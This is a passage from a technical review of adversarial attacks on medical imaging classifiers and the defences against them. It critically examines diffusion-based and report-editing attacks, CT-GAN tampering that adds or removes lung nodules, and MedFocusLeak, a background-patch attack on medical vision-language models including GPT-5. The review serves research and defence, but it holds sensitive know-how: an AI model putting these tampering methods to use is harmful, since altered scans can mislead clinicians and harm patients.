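Pal and colleagues use the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is an invented word with no initial meaning. They train the word's encoding along with the text encoder and, like Prompt2Perturb, reconstruct the X-ray in one jump from a noisy latent. They do not give the range of noise steps, so the calculation for step 50 can't be repeated for their attack.

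In the binary version, the classifier detects only atelectasis, and the loss pushes its answer towards the opposite of the true label. The multi-disease version raises the classifier's loss over all 15 labels together. It also adds a penalty based on the features of VGG19, a network trained on photographs, to keep the image realistic.

The multi-disease loss doesn't quite match the rule for success. The loss rewards any wrong label, including false alarms, but the attack succeeds only if the classifier misses every finding present. A healthy X-ray has no disease to miss, so any attack on it would count as a success unless "No Finding" is one of the 15 labels. The published examples suggest that it is. Three of the five X-rays shown for this version were originally labelled "No Finding", and the attack made the classifier report consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), effusion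 (fluid around the lung) and an enlarged heart. In another example, the label changed from effusion to emphysema.

The AUROC fell furthest under the diffusion attack in every test:

| Attack | Binary: DenseNet | Binary: ResNet | Binary: EfficientNet | Multi: DenseNet | Multi: ResNet | Multi: EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| FGSM | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
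| PGD | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Diffusion attack | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

Pal and colleagues give no success rates, but the binary AUROCs put a ceiling on them. After a successful attack, a diseased X-ray scores 0.5 or less and a healthy one scores more than 0.5. Every diseased image that the attack succeeded on therefore ranks below every healthy one that it succeeded on. If the attack works on a share s of each group, at least s² of all diseased–healthy pairs are in the wrong order, and

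AUROC ≤ 1 − s².

An AUROC of 0.39 therefore allows a success rate of at most 78% on DenseNet. The limits are 77% for EfficientNet and 66% for ResNet. These figures assume equal success on diseased and healthy X-rays. They also include images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, because success is judged against the true label, not the classifier's earlier answer. The attack is strong, but a white-box attack can be stronger. Finlayson and colleagues used one to add pixel noise that lowered their classifiers' AUROC to 0.000.

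The diffusion attack also had the best similarity scores, averaged over the binary and multi-disease tests:

| Attack | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.52 | 0.81 | 145.55 |
| PGD | 0.81 | 0.61 | 86.24 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.85 | 0.24 | 62.58 |
| Diffusion attack | 0.91 | 0.17 | 51.23 |

The multi-disease attack minimises a distance between features of a network trained on photographs. LPIPS measures something similar, so it is not a fully independent check on that attack. It is a more independent check on Prompt2Perturb, which achieved a low LPIPS without optimising a measure of this kind.

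### The clinician's readings

Clinical judgement matters more than any of these scores. Pal and colleagues report that clinical interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of binary and 73.8% of multi-disease adversarial images, though the second figure appears only in the abstract. The main text of the ultrasound study describes no reader study.

Apparently only one clinician judged the images, since Pal and colleagues refer to "the clinician" and call for several radiologists with different levels of expertise and a formal analysis of their agreement. They do not give the number of images. The smallest samples that would produce these percentages are 47 unchanged out of 49 for the binary images and 31 out of 42 for the multi-disease ones. The 95% confidence intervals would then be about 86% to 99% and 59% to 85%, respectively, and larger samples would narrow both.

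The gap between the two figures may exaggerate how much worse the multi-disease attack did. A reader who considers 15 findings has 15 chances to change one. If "unchanged" means that none of them changed, and each had an independent 2% chance of changing, about 74% of the images would count as unchanged, even though 2% per finding is lower than the 4.1% rate of change in the binary test. The paper doesn't define "unchanged" precisely enough to tell whether this explains the gap.

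Some readings would also change without any attack, because a clinician who reads the same X-ray twice will sometimes give two different answers. The study reports no repeat readings of unaltered images to measure how often this happens. It also doesn't describe the display or report whether the clinician saw the original and altered X-rays side by side, which could make it easy to repeat the first answer. An unchanged reading can also be wrong, since the clinician may miss a faint collapse in both images.

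Even with these gaps, the binary result is the best evidence from either study that a text-guided attack can leave the diagnosis unchanged. In the multi-disease attack, about one image in four got a different reading, and those cases can't count as clear failures of the classifier until someone establishes why the reading changed.

### Pixel attacks that were too weak

The claim that text-guided attacks beat pixel noise depends on how well the researchers ran the noise attacks, and there are signs of problems with these in both studies. The ultrasound study used a budget of ε = 0.05 for FGSM and ε = 0.03 for PGD, which ran for 200 steps of 0.007. These budgets are about 13 and 8 grey levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, but closer to 3 and 2 if the researchers applied them after the usual rescaling for these networks.

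PGD did worse than FGSM on all nine combinations of dataset and network, with success rates between 0.16 and 0.57. The smaller budget is a poor explanation, because Ma and colleagues brought three undefended medical classifiers to almost zero accuracy with PGD at 1/255. Medghalchi and colleagues cite that study to support the claim that medical networks are especially vulnerable. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), when a one-step attack beats an iterative one, the iterative search has usually got stuck. On undefended networks, a mistake in the set-up seems at least as likely.

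Pal and colleagues do not report ε. In three of their six tests, PGD left the AUROC higher than FGSM did, and on the binary ResNet it lowered the AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.75. FGSM barely affected that network either, even though the conspicuous noise in the FGSM images means the budget must have been large. The Carlini–Wagner results are also surprising, because the smallest change that works on a network this easy to fool should be nearly invisible, but an SSIM of 0.85 suggests a more visible one.

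The fixed-budget attacks are also at a disadvantage in the similarity scores because PGD tends to use up its whole budget, while Prompt2Perturb picks the closest of up to 500 candidates. A fair test would let PGD search for a closer image too, for example by finding the smallest ε that works on each scan.

Such a test might well reverse the ranking. By the SSIM formula, noise of one grey level scores about 0.98 or higher wherever the image isn't nearly black, compared with 0.91 for the X-ray attack and 0.85 for Prompt2Perturb with DenseNet121 on BUSI. If one grey level is enough to fool these classifiers, as it was in Ma and colleagues' experiments, then plain PGD would be stronger than the text-guided attacks and, by SSIM, closer to the original image. This is a prediction, since nobody has run the experiment on the same networks.

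### Scores from successful images only

Medghalchi and colleagues score only successful attacks, so each method's averages come from a different set of scans. On UDIAT with DenseNet121, PGD succeeded on 17% of images and FGSM on 97%. The scans on which PGD succeeded were probably near the classifier's decision boundary. FID also tends to be too high for small samples, which counts against PGD. Scoring every method on the scans that all of them managed to attack would remove both problems.

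The SSIM column is more doubtful. Across the 36 combinations of dataset, network and attack, SSIM correlates with the success rate at r = 0.94, but there is no obvious reason why a successful image should look less like its original because the attack failed on other scans. The clearest case is PGD on UDIAT with DenseNet121. Its SSIM of 0.11 would mean that the altered scans barely resemble the originals, but its LPIPS of 0.07 is the best in the study.

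Both numbers make sense if groups of images with no successful attacks were averaged in as zeros, since zero is the worst plausible SSIM but a perfect LPIPS. This is a guess from the pattern, and it does not explain every row. Still, PGD's low SSIM is hard to accept as a real measurement. It was below FGSM's in all nine combinations despite PGD's smaller budget, whereas *Securing the Diagnosis of Medical Imaging* reports the opposite order on all three of its datasets and describes it as expected.

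This problem affects the comparison with Diff-PGD on DenseNet121 and ResNet34 much less. Both attacks succeeded on most images on those models, so neither average could include many zeros.

### Blended clusters and a missing control

Medghalchi and colleagues also use a t-SNE plot to argue that their images are hard to tell from clean ones. Such a plot places items with many features on a flat map so that similar items end up close together. They plotted features from the last layer of ResNet34, and the Prompt2Perturb images mixed with the clean ones more thoroughly than the other attacks' images did.

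A successful attack would itself cause some of the mixing in that layer. The network bases its decision on these features, so an attack that makes it call a benign tumour malignant has to move the image's features towards those of clean malignant scans. The flat map also discards most of the information in the 512 features, so two groups can overlap on it and still be easy to separate using all the features. Ma and colleagues trained simple detectors on such internal features and separated attacked medical images from clean ones with an AUC above 98%. They tested only pixel attacks, so the result doesn't carry over to Prompt2Perturb, but a trained detector is the right kind of test, and the ultrasound paper doesn't report one.

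Neither study reports a control that passes scans through the generator without attacking them. Blurring in the generator probably accounts for some of the LPIPS distance in both studies, and it may also cause some of the classifier's errors. The ultrasound paper's closest equivalent to a control is the version without the noise-prediction term, but that version still attacks the classifier.

Plain reconstruction, the missing control, is unlikely to explain the success rates by itself. It would have to damage the images badly to make ResNet34 misclassify 97% of the BUSI scans it had classified correctly, and an average LPIPS of 0.12 doesn't suggest such damage. But reconstruction could explain a good part of the lower rates, such as the 74% for SqueezeNet1.1 on BUS-BRA.

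### What survives, and who has checked it

These criticisms don't rule out the basic vulnerability. Someone with full access to a classifier can train a text encoder so that an off-the-shelf image generator with no medical training returns a slightly altered scan that the classifier usually gets wrong. This took Medghalchi and colleagues about three minutes per image on one GPU. Neither study tested whether the altered scans also cause errors in a classifier that the attacker could not access, which Pal and colleagues list as a limitation.

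The advantage over Diff-PGD in LPIPS and FID is also fairly well supported, because it appeared on every dataset and network. Its size is less certain because Medghalchi and colleagues ran Diff-PGD with its settings for ImageNet photographs, and settings chosen for ultrasound might have narrowed the gap. The evidence for the claimed advantage over ordinary pixel noise is much weaker, because the noise attacks in both studies performed far worse than others' noise attacks on similar networks.

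Searches up to October 2026 found no independent replication of Prompt2Perturb and no published reply to it. Medghalchi (2026) presented it again as a poster at a machine learning symposium in July. The X-ray study is the closest to a follow-up, but it changes the images, the prompt and part of the loss, and doesn't rerun the original attack. The X-ray study also describes the ultrasound work as limited to two classes, although the BUSI dataset has three.

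Medghalchi and colleagues say their code is public, so a replication should be feasible. The two most informative experiments would take little compute. One would run PGD on the same classifiers with changes limited to one grey level, and the other would pass the same scans through the generator with the text encoder left untrained.

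## When the edit changes the diagnosis

When an edit adds or removes signs of disease, a classifier that changes its answer may be right, in which case the image is not strictly an adversarial example. This may have happened in Pal and colleagues' experiments, where a clinician's reading stayed the same after the edit for 95.9% of images in binary classification but only 73.8% in multi-disease classification.

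"Correct diagnosis" can mean either the finding an expert would read from the image or the disease the patient has. The two usually agree on an untouched scan, but an edit can make them differ. If someone erases a tumour from the file, the image shows healthy lung while the patient still has cancer. The definition of an adversarial example uses the first meaning because the classifier receives only the image. A hospital must also consider the second, because the patient goes untreated whether the classifier or the file is wrong.

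### From an edited report to a new X-ray

Rafferty and colleagues introduced CoRPA, the Concept-based Report Perturbation Attack, in 2025. It edits a radiologist's report and generates a new chest X-ray from the edited version. They used MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a public collection of chest X-rays with reports, and sorted the images into six classes: healthy, cancer, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pleural effusion, pneumonia and pneumothorax.

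A consultant radiologist picked out phrases that point to each class and helped group them into 17 clinical concepts. Cancer has five concepts, including "mass" and "nodule", while healthy has only one, "unremarkable". The attack then works as follows:

1. A program searches the report for the phrases, ignores negated statements such as "no evidence of", and records each concept as present or absent.
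2. It makes four random edits to this record. Two stay within the class, for example by replacing "fluid" with "meniscus sign" (the curved upper edge of fluid in the chest), which also indicates an effusion. The other two go across classes by adding a concept from a second class, such as "infection" for pneumonia.
3. It rewrites the report to match, using sentences from other reports for the new concepts.
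4. A Stable Diffusion model adapted to chest X-rays generates an image from the rewritten report.

The healthy and cardiomegaly classes have one concept each, so all four of their edits go across classes. Editing the 3,590 original X-rays produced 14,360 new images, about 19% of them from within-class edits.

CoRPA edits reports at random and does not search for an image that fools a classifier. Rafferty and colleagues also tested the same images on all seven of their classifiers, so CoRPA is closer to a stress test than to an attack. The generator works from the text alone, so even a within-class edit produces an image of a different chest instead of an altered scan of the same patient. The image's label therefore has to come from the rewritten report.

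### How CoRPA counts errors

For a within-class edit, the classifier counts as correct if its predicted label stays the same. For an across-class edit, it counts as correct only if its top two predictions are the original class and the added class. Averaged over the seven classifiers, CoRPA's success rate was 47.3% for within-class edits, 88.2% for across-class edits and 80.1% overall.

The across-class rule gives these verdicts:

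| Original class | Added class | Classifier's top two | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | Pneumonia | Pneumonia, effusion | Correct |
| Effusion | Pneumonia | Pneumonia, cardiomegaly | Error |
| Healthy | Effusion | Healthy, effusion | Correct |
| Healthy | Effusion | Effusion, pneumonia | Error |

The rule makes some sense when both labels are diseases, since a patient can have both, but none when the original is healthy, because a patient with an effusion is not healthy. Rafferty and colleagues follow this logic when they label the original X-rays, where any sign of disease rules out the label "unremarkable". But the scoring rule as written counts it as an error when a classifier finds the new effusion and ranks "healthy" last. Healthy originals account for 6,480 of the new images, or 45% of the whole set and 56% of the across-class images.

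The rule also produces high error rates without any attack. There are 15 ways to choose two classes out of six, so a classifier that ranked the classes at random would fail on 14 of every 15 across-class images. A second useful comparison is a classifier that ignores the image and always ranks effusion first and healthy second. Its error rates follow from the class sizes, if each other class is equally likely to be added:

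| Classifier | Within class | Across classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven tested | 47.3% | 88.2% |
| Random ranking | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| Always effusion, then healthy | 46.8% | 86% to 89% |

(The range depends on whether "healthy" can itself be the added class.) The tested classifiers therefore scored about the same as one that doesn't use the X-ray, so the overall 80.1% is weak evidence of an effective attack. The classifiers may still have learned something from the images.

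Errors on clean images may inflate the success rates further. Rafferty and colleagues define success as the share of adversarial images that the classifier gets wrong, and they describe no step that removes originals it had already misclassified. The within-class rule could be read as a comparison with the classifier's own earlier answer, which would partly solve the problem, but the across-class rule could not. The classifiers were already poor at recognizing several diseases in the original X-rays. Their best average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks true cases above others, was 0.18 for cancer and 0.29 for pneumonia. X-rays with several diseases also appear once under each label, so a classifier that gives one top answer per image must get at least one copy wrong.

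Many real patients have two of the diseases, so Rafferty and colleagues could have used these duplicated X-rays as a control by measuring how often the classifiers rank both diseases in the top two on an unaltered image. They also needed images generated from the unaltered reports, to separate the effect of the edited concepts from the effect of replacing a real X-ray with a synthetic one, but they describe neither control.

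### Whether the generated X-rays show the findings

Rafferty and colleagues do not describe having radiologists check that the generated images show the findings in the reports. They present how little clinical work the method needs as an advantage, since the radiologist chose the concepts in under an hour and the rest of the process needs no clinician. But if the report describes a meniscus sign and the generator leaves it out, a classifier that finds no effusion may be right.

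Some evidence suggests this happened often. The seven classifiers' mean AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.85 on the original X-rays but fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 on the generated ones. If the edits exposed particular weaknesses, we would expect a larger gap to remain between good and bad classifiers. We would see similar scores near 0.5 if the images contained little evidence of their assigned labels, or if none of the classifiers could read synthetic X-rays. AUROCs for the "healthy" class were somewhat higher, at 0.61 to 0.68, so the images contained at least some information.

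Prompt length could be one cause. The usual Stable Diffusion text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, or word fragments, and CoRPA inserts the new finding in the second-to-last sentence. Unless the program shortened long reports or used a different encoder, the edit may have been cut off before it reached the generator. Radiologists could have found such failures by reading a few hundred of the images without seeing the reports.

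### The argument for clinically realistic errors

Rafferty and colleagues argue that pixel noise has no clinical content, while missed and misread findings harm patients every day. They cite a figure attributing 43% of malpractice claims to common errors such as missed lesions and pneumothoraces. They say within-class edits mimic how radiologists recognise the same disease by different signs, and across-class edits mimic a misdiagnosis.

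The first half of this argument is good. A classifier should recognise an effusion by any of its usual signs, and an edit within the class doesn't change the intended label. With checked images and a control, such edits would be a useful test that pixel noise cannot replace.

The across-class comparison doesn't work as well. When a radiologist wrongly reports pneumonia, the report is wrong but the X-ray stays the same. CoRPA generates a new X-ray that the wrong report would describe correctly, so a classifier that then reports pneumonia hasn't repeated the radiologist's mistake.

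Rafferty and colleagues also point out that the three classifiers most vulnerable to CoRPA were the most resistant to SimBA, a black-box noise attack. But CoRPA's overall success rates against the seven classifiers ranged only from 76.1% to 82.2%, so the scoring problems could easily have changed the classifiers' ranking.

### Scans altered to mislead radiologists as well

*CT-GAN* describes an attack designed to change the diagnosis. The program cuts a small cube out of a lung scan, blanks the centre and fills it in with one of two GANs. The first, trained on nodules 10 to 16 mm wide, adds large nodules. The second, trained on nodules under 3 mm, replaces large nodules with tissue that looks harmless.

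The three radiologists in its blind trial, and a lung cancer screening program, gave these diagnoses on the 80 scans:

| Scans | Number | Radiologists reported cancer | Program reported cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, no cancer | 10 | 0 of 30 readings | 0 of 10 |
| Untouched, cancer | 10 | 29 of 30 readings | 10 of 10 |
| Cancer added | 30 | 89 of 90 readings | 30 of 30 |
| Cancer removed | 30 | 9 of 90 readings | 4 of 30 |

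The radiologists were almost always right on the untouched scans, so carelessness cannot explain the changed diagnoses. The paper's summary slightly overstates the result. It describes the program as completely fooled and gives a 95.8% success rate for removals, but the counts above give 90% for the radiologists and 87% for the program.

The program and the radiologists mostly gave the same answers on the altered scans, so by the strict definition the program usually made no mistake. *CT-GAN* counts its answers as wrong because it compares them with annotations of the untouched scans, which is reasonable for a study of what tampering could do to patients. But a more robust classifier would still report the false nodule, perhaps with more confidence.

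In the mammogram study by Zhou and colleagues, GANs added or removed signs of cancer, and the classifier's measured performance depended heavily on how the altered images were labelled. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.82 on the real images. On the altered ones it reached 0.94, with each image labelled by whether the GAN was meant to add or remove signs of cancer. Under the original labels, the same scores would give an AUROC of 0.06, because every label would be reversed.

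Unlike Rafferty and colleagues, they counted successes only among images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the edit. The classifier changed its answer on 42 of 44 cancer images after the removal and on 209 of 319 normal images after the insertion, or 69.1% overall. The reader study asked radiologists only whether the mammograms were real, so the new labels are based only on what the GANs were trained to produce. The classifier's higher AUROC might mean that the GANs drew cancer convincingly, or that they exaggerated a few cues the classifier relies on. Radiologists would have to diagnose the altered images to settle which is true.

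### Changes confined to the background

An attacker could try to preserve the diagnosis by leaving the lesion alone. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to attack medical vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. The attack, MedFocusLeak, uses a segmentation network to outline the region of diagnostic interest. It then changes only the pixels in the ten largest square patches outside that region, by at most 16/255.

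The changes make the patches resemble a picture with the wrong diagnosis written on it, as measured by four public image-text networks. A second term in the loss shifts the network's attention weights from the lesion to the patches. These weights determine how much each part of the image contributes. The attacker does not need access to the target model.

A language model scored how much each answer differed from the one given for the original image. On chest X-rays, the attack scored 0.73 against InternVL-8B, an open model, and 0.46 against OpenAI's GPT-5, while the best earlier attacks scored 0.70 and 0.37. The scoring model did not compare the answers with the true diagnosis, so a change from a wrong answer to a right one could also raise the score.

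If an attack leaves the lesion's pixels unchanged, the lesion is still there. This is a better argument that the label still holds than a low LPIPS, but it doesn't cover the rest of the image. On a chest X-ray, the area outside one finding may contain another, and a healthy scan has no lesion to outline. A budget of 16 grey levels is also twice the contrast of the faint nodule in the earlier example, so an attacker could add one to a patch without breaking the rules. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on an accurate segmentation.

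Their human evaluation doesn't settle whether the edits change the diagnosis. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, compared answers before and after the attack and rated how well the altered images had kept their quality. The average rating was 3.5 out of 5, where 3 meant the changes were noticeable but the image could still be interpreted, and 5 meant the image was indistinguishable from the original. That average is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the changes are imperceptible. Ghosh and colleagues do not describe a test in which the interns diagnosed images without knowing which had been altered.

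### Texture changes and borderline lesions

Scanners differ in how sharp and grainy their images are. If an attack changes a CT scan's grain no more than a switch to another scanner would, and radiologists give the same diagnosis, a change in the classifier's prediction is an error. This matters because the same error could occur when the hospital buys a new scanner.

But texture can be a sign of disease. A fine, net-like pattern at the base of the lungs may be early scarring, so a texture change that is harmless when spread evenly across the image could alter the diagnosis when confined to that area. Researchers who claim that a change is within scanner variation should compare it with real scans of the same patient, or of a phantom, from two machines, looking at where the texture changes as well as how much.

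With a borderline lesion, which may have no settled label, disagreement between readers is easy to quantify. Suppose a share p of readers would call the lesion suspicious. Two independent readers then disagree about the same untouched image with probability

2p(1 − p).

This is 18% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5. An attacker who selects lesions near p = 0.5 will probably also find the classifier easy to flip.

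Tramèr and colleagues allow for this in their formal definitions, which also let the source of true labels mark an image as unlabelable. An altered image has changed class only if it has a clear label that differs from the original. With three radiologists, their 70% rule for a new label would require all three to agree.

The 70% threshold was meant to show that a label had changed, so researchers should not treat an image that misses it as proof that the label stayed the same. If all ten radiologists saw a nodule in the original image and six no longer see it after the edit, only 60% support the new label, but the old label hasn't been preserved either. A medical study therefore needs to classify labels as preserved, changed or indeterminate.

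### Testing whether the label survived

A workable test would combine the best parts of these studies:

1. Choose scans whose diagnosis a biopsy, a follow-up scan or a more detailed examination has confirmed, and analyse borderline cases separately.
2. Mix the attacked images with the originals, second copies of the originals, and versions regenerated without an attack.
3. Give them to several radiologists who work independently, do not know which images are altered, and never see two versions of the same scan in one session.
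4. Ask for an ordinary diagnosis, with the location of each finding and the reader's confidence in it.
5. Compare how often the diagnosis changes between an original and its attacked version with how often it changes between the original and its second copy.

A biopsy confirms what the patient has, so it can show that the original label is right and that the readers are competent, but not that the altered image still contains the finding. If a GAN removes a biopsy-proven cancer from a mammogram, the biopsy result is still correct but the image no longer shows the cancer, so readers have to judge the altered image itself.

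Similarly, high agreement between readers is evidence that an image has a clear label, but only a comparison with the original can show that the edit kept the same label. In *CT-GAN*, the radiologists and the program reached a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, even though most of the scans had been altered to show the wrong diagnosis.

The second copies provide the baseline for that comparison. Suppose radiologists change their diagnosis on 5% of repeated originals, and the researchers want to rule out a rise to 10% on attacked images. If the attack truly has no effect, they need about 235 independent readings of repeated originals and 235 of attacked images for an 80% chance of ruling out that rise at the usual one-sided 5% level. Five radiologists reading the same 47 scans would also produce 235 readings, but these would not be independent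 because their answers on any one scan are related.

Whole-image labels can also hide a change. If an attack erases one of two nodules, the correct label is still "nodule present". *CT-GAN* illustrates how much detail such labels lose. On untouched scans with cancer, the radiologists got 29 of 30 diagnoses right but found only 60 of 69 nodules. Image readers should mark each lesion, and researchers should measure its size and contrast before and after the attack. Pal and colleagues likewise recommend locating the disease and having radiologists score images in a structured way.

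Finally, researchers need to count the images on which both the classifier fails and the diagnosis stays the same, because separate averages don't determine that number. If an attack fools the classifier on 80% of images and preserves the diagnosis on 80%, the overlap could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. It will be near the lower end if the attack works partly by removing the disease, because the images whose diagnosis changed will then be among its apparent successes.

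## Defences and testing beyond a fixed norm

Developers can train a classifier on attacked images, clean or screen each image before classification, or control who can alter a scan. Most of the technical defences come from research on pixel noise, and few studies have tested them on images from a diffusion model.

### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe adversarial training as a minimax problem, in which the developer minimises the worst loss that an attacker can cause:

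min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, the training program repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of images and run PGD on them, using the classifier's current weights.
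2. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, keeping the original labels.
3. Make new attacked images for the next batch, because the old ones were aimed at weights that have since changed.

If the program solved the inner problem exactly, a low enough loss would guarantee that no change in S could fool the classifier on those images, but PGD only approximates the solution. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and got similar final losses every time. This is good evidence that other gradient attacks won't do much more damage, but it isn't proof. Their classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried.

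They also found that a network needs much more capacity to resist attacks than to classify clean images. This complicates Ma and colleagues' warning that oversized networks make medical classifiers fragile. A smaller network might be less fragile after ordinary training, but it could be less suited to adversarial training.

Adversarial training only lowers the loss within a set of allowed perturbations, usually an L∞ ball of a few grey levels. If a diffusion model redraws the edge of a rib one pixel to the side, some pixels may change by 50 grey levels or more. The new image is then far outside the ball, where the training does not limit the loss. Instruct2Attack, for example, left an adversarially trained Swin-L with 4.98% accuracy. Enlarging the ball is a poor remedy, because a ball large enough to include the moved rib also includes images with a faint nodule erased. Mądry and colleagues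 recognised this limitation and called for broader notions of perceptual similarity.

### Defences in the chest X-ray study

Pal and colleagues tested three defences, apparently on their multi-disease EfficientNet, judging by the undefended scores. Its AUROC on clean images was 0.7989.

| Attack | No defence | Smoothing | JPEG compression | Adversarial training, 50% | Adversarial training, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
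| Diffusion attack | 0.4441 | 0.4578 | 0.4646 | 0.4937 | 0.5362 |
| FGSM | 0.5232 | 0.5360 | 0.5246 | 0.5681 | 0.5813 |
| PGD | 0.4959 | 0.5118 | 0.5329 | 0.5769 | 0.5985 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.5080 | 0.5120 | 0.5247 | 0.5749 | 0.5991 |

Even the best defence left the classifier barely better than guessing under the diffusion attack. It recovered 26% of the AUROC lost to the attack, compared with 6% for JPEG compression and 4% for smoothing.

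Pal and colleagues suggest that defences designed for pixel noise may not carry over to generated changes. The table is weak evidence for that, because smoothing and compression hardly helped against pixel noise either. The 75% version of adversarial training recovered 21% of the loss under FGSM, 34% under PGD and 31% under Carlini–Wagner, and its benefit against the diffusion attack was within that range. Scores under the diffusion attack are the lowest in every column, but they were also the lowest before any defence was applied.

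Smoothing did surprisingly little against FGSM, whose noise was conspicuous and fine-grained. The filter may have been mild, or the blur itself may have hurt the classifier's performance. The paper doesn't report the filter's width, the JPEG quality, or how the defended classifiers performed on clean X-rays.

The paper also does not state that the researchers reran the attack against each defended classifier. It describes adding generated X-rays to the training set and retraining, unlike the minimax procedure, which makes new attacks as the weights change. If the researchers tested the retrained classifier on images made to fool the old one, 0.5362 measures how well old attacks transfer. An attacker who targeted the new classifier would probably push the AUROC lower. The same doubt applies to smoothing and compression, because an attacker who knows about the filter can include it when computing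 the gradient.

Some of the labels used in the retraining may also be wrong. Each generated X-ray keeps the label of its original, but the clinician's reading changed for 26.2% of the multi-disease images. If any of those images had really lost a finding, they would have taught the classifier to report a disease that the image doesn't show. A developer who trains on generated scans needs a radiologist to check at least a sample of them first.

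### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues kept the minimax formula but replaced the norm ball with all images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. Their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), solves the inner problem with a faster version of their LPIPS attack that skips the final step of bringing an image back within the limit. Some training images therefore lie slightly outside it.

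They tested PAT on 100 categories of ImageNet photographs. "All five" in the table is the share of photographs that a model classified correctly under all five attacks: L∞ noise, L2 noise, changes to JPEG data, warping and recolouring. PAT's training did not include any of these attacks.

| Training | Clean | L∞ noise | Warping | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
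| L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Ordinary adversarial training can protect against only a narrow range of attacks. The classifier in the L∞ row withstood L∞ noise on more than half the photographs, but warping on fewer than one in twenty. PAT was somewhat less resistant to L∞ noise but much more resistant to warping. A single LPIPS limit can cover noise, warping and recolouring, whereas an L∞ or L2 ball would have to be enormous to cover all three.

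The obvious alternative is to train on several attacks at once. On CIFAR-10, the best version reached 21.4% accuracy against all the attacks combined, compared with 21.9% and 27.8% for two versions of PAT. It also took about four times as long to train as PAT.

PAT's accuracy on clean photographs fell by 16.5 percentage points, a loss that would be hard to accept in a diagnostic classifier. LPA, the strongest LPIPS attack, still made it misclassify nearly every photograph. None of the five unseen attacks used a diffusion model, and the experiments did not include medical images. A medical version would also need an LPIPS limit small enough to exclude images in which the attack has removed a lesion.

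### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

Purification tries to remove the attack from the image without changing the classifier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds random noise to the image and then denoises it. The noise has to be strong enough to drown out the adversarial change but weak enough to preserve the image's content.

That balance is difficult for faint abnormalities. If noise makes up 10% of the variance on a brightness scale from −1 to 1, its standard deviation is about 0.32. A difference of 8 grey levels is about 0.06 on this scale, so the noise is about five times as strong as an adversarial change of that size, but also about five times as strong as the contrast of a nodule 8 grey levels brighter than its surroundings. If the nodule covers 20 by 20 pixels, averaging over its 400 pixels makes it stand out by almost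 4 standard deviations, and a good denoiser could keep it. A nodule of 5 by 5 pixels would stand out by only about 1, and the diffusion model might well replace it with ordinary lung.

Experiments on photographs show similar drawbacks. In Lee and Kim (2023), *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as the purifier added more noise, while accuracy under attack rose at first. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports that a diffusion purifier pulls unfamiliar images towards the purifier's training data, which can itself cause misclassification. In a hospital, unfamiliar images would include those of rare diseases. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also reports that purifiers mostly smooth the perturbation and seldom restore the original image.

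### Why the attacker must know about the defence

An adaptive attack targets the purifier and the classifier together. This is hard to do against a diffusion purifier because the gradient has to pass through many denoising steps, which can take more memory than is available, and because the purifier adds different random noise each time it runs.

Researchers have several ways round these problems. One, called BPDA, runs the purifier normally but computes the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. Lee and Kim instead sent the gradient through a shortened denoising process with fewer steps and averaged it over 20 random runs. They attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with the same L∞ budget of 8/255 each time:

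| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45% |
| PGD, with the gradient from a numerical solver | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack, with the gradient from shortened denoising | 63.60% |
| PGD, with the gradient from shortened denoising | 46.84% |

All four rows use the same defence and budget, so the difference of almost 35 points comes entirely from how well the attack was run. The original DiffPure experiments reported 70.64% under AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). Another diffusion purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under Lee and Kim's attack.

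*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains why BPDA is a weak test of diffusion purifiers. They noticeably change even clean images, so BPDA gets a misleading gradient by treating them as if they did nothing. BPDA is effective against JPEG compression and Gaussian smoothing because their output stays close to the original image. Pal and colleagues could therefore have tested adaptive attacks on those two defences with fairly little effort.

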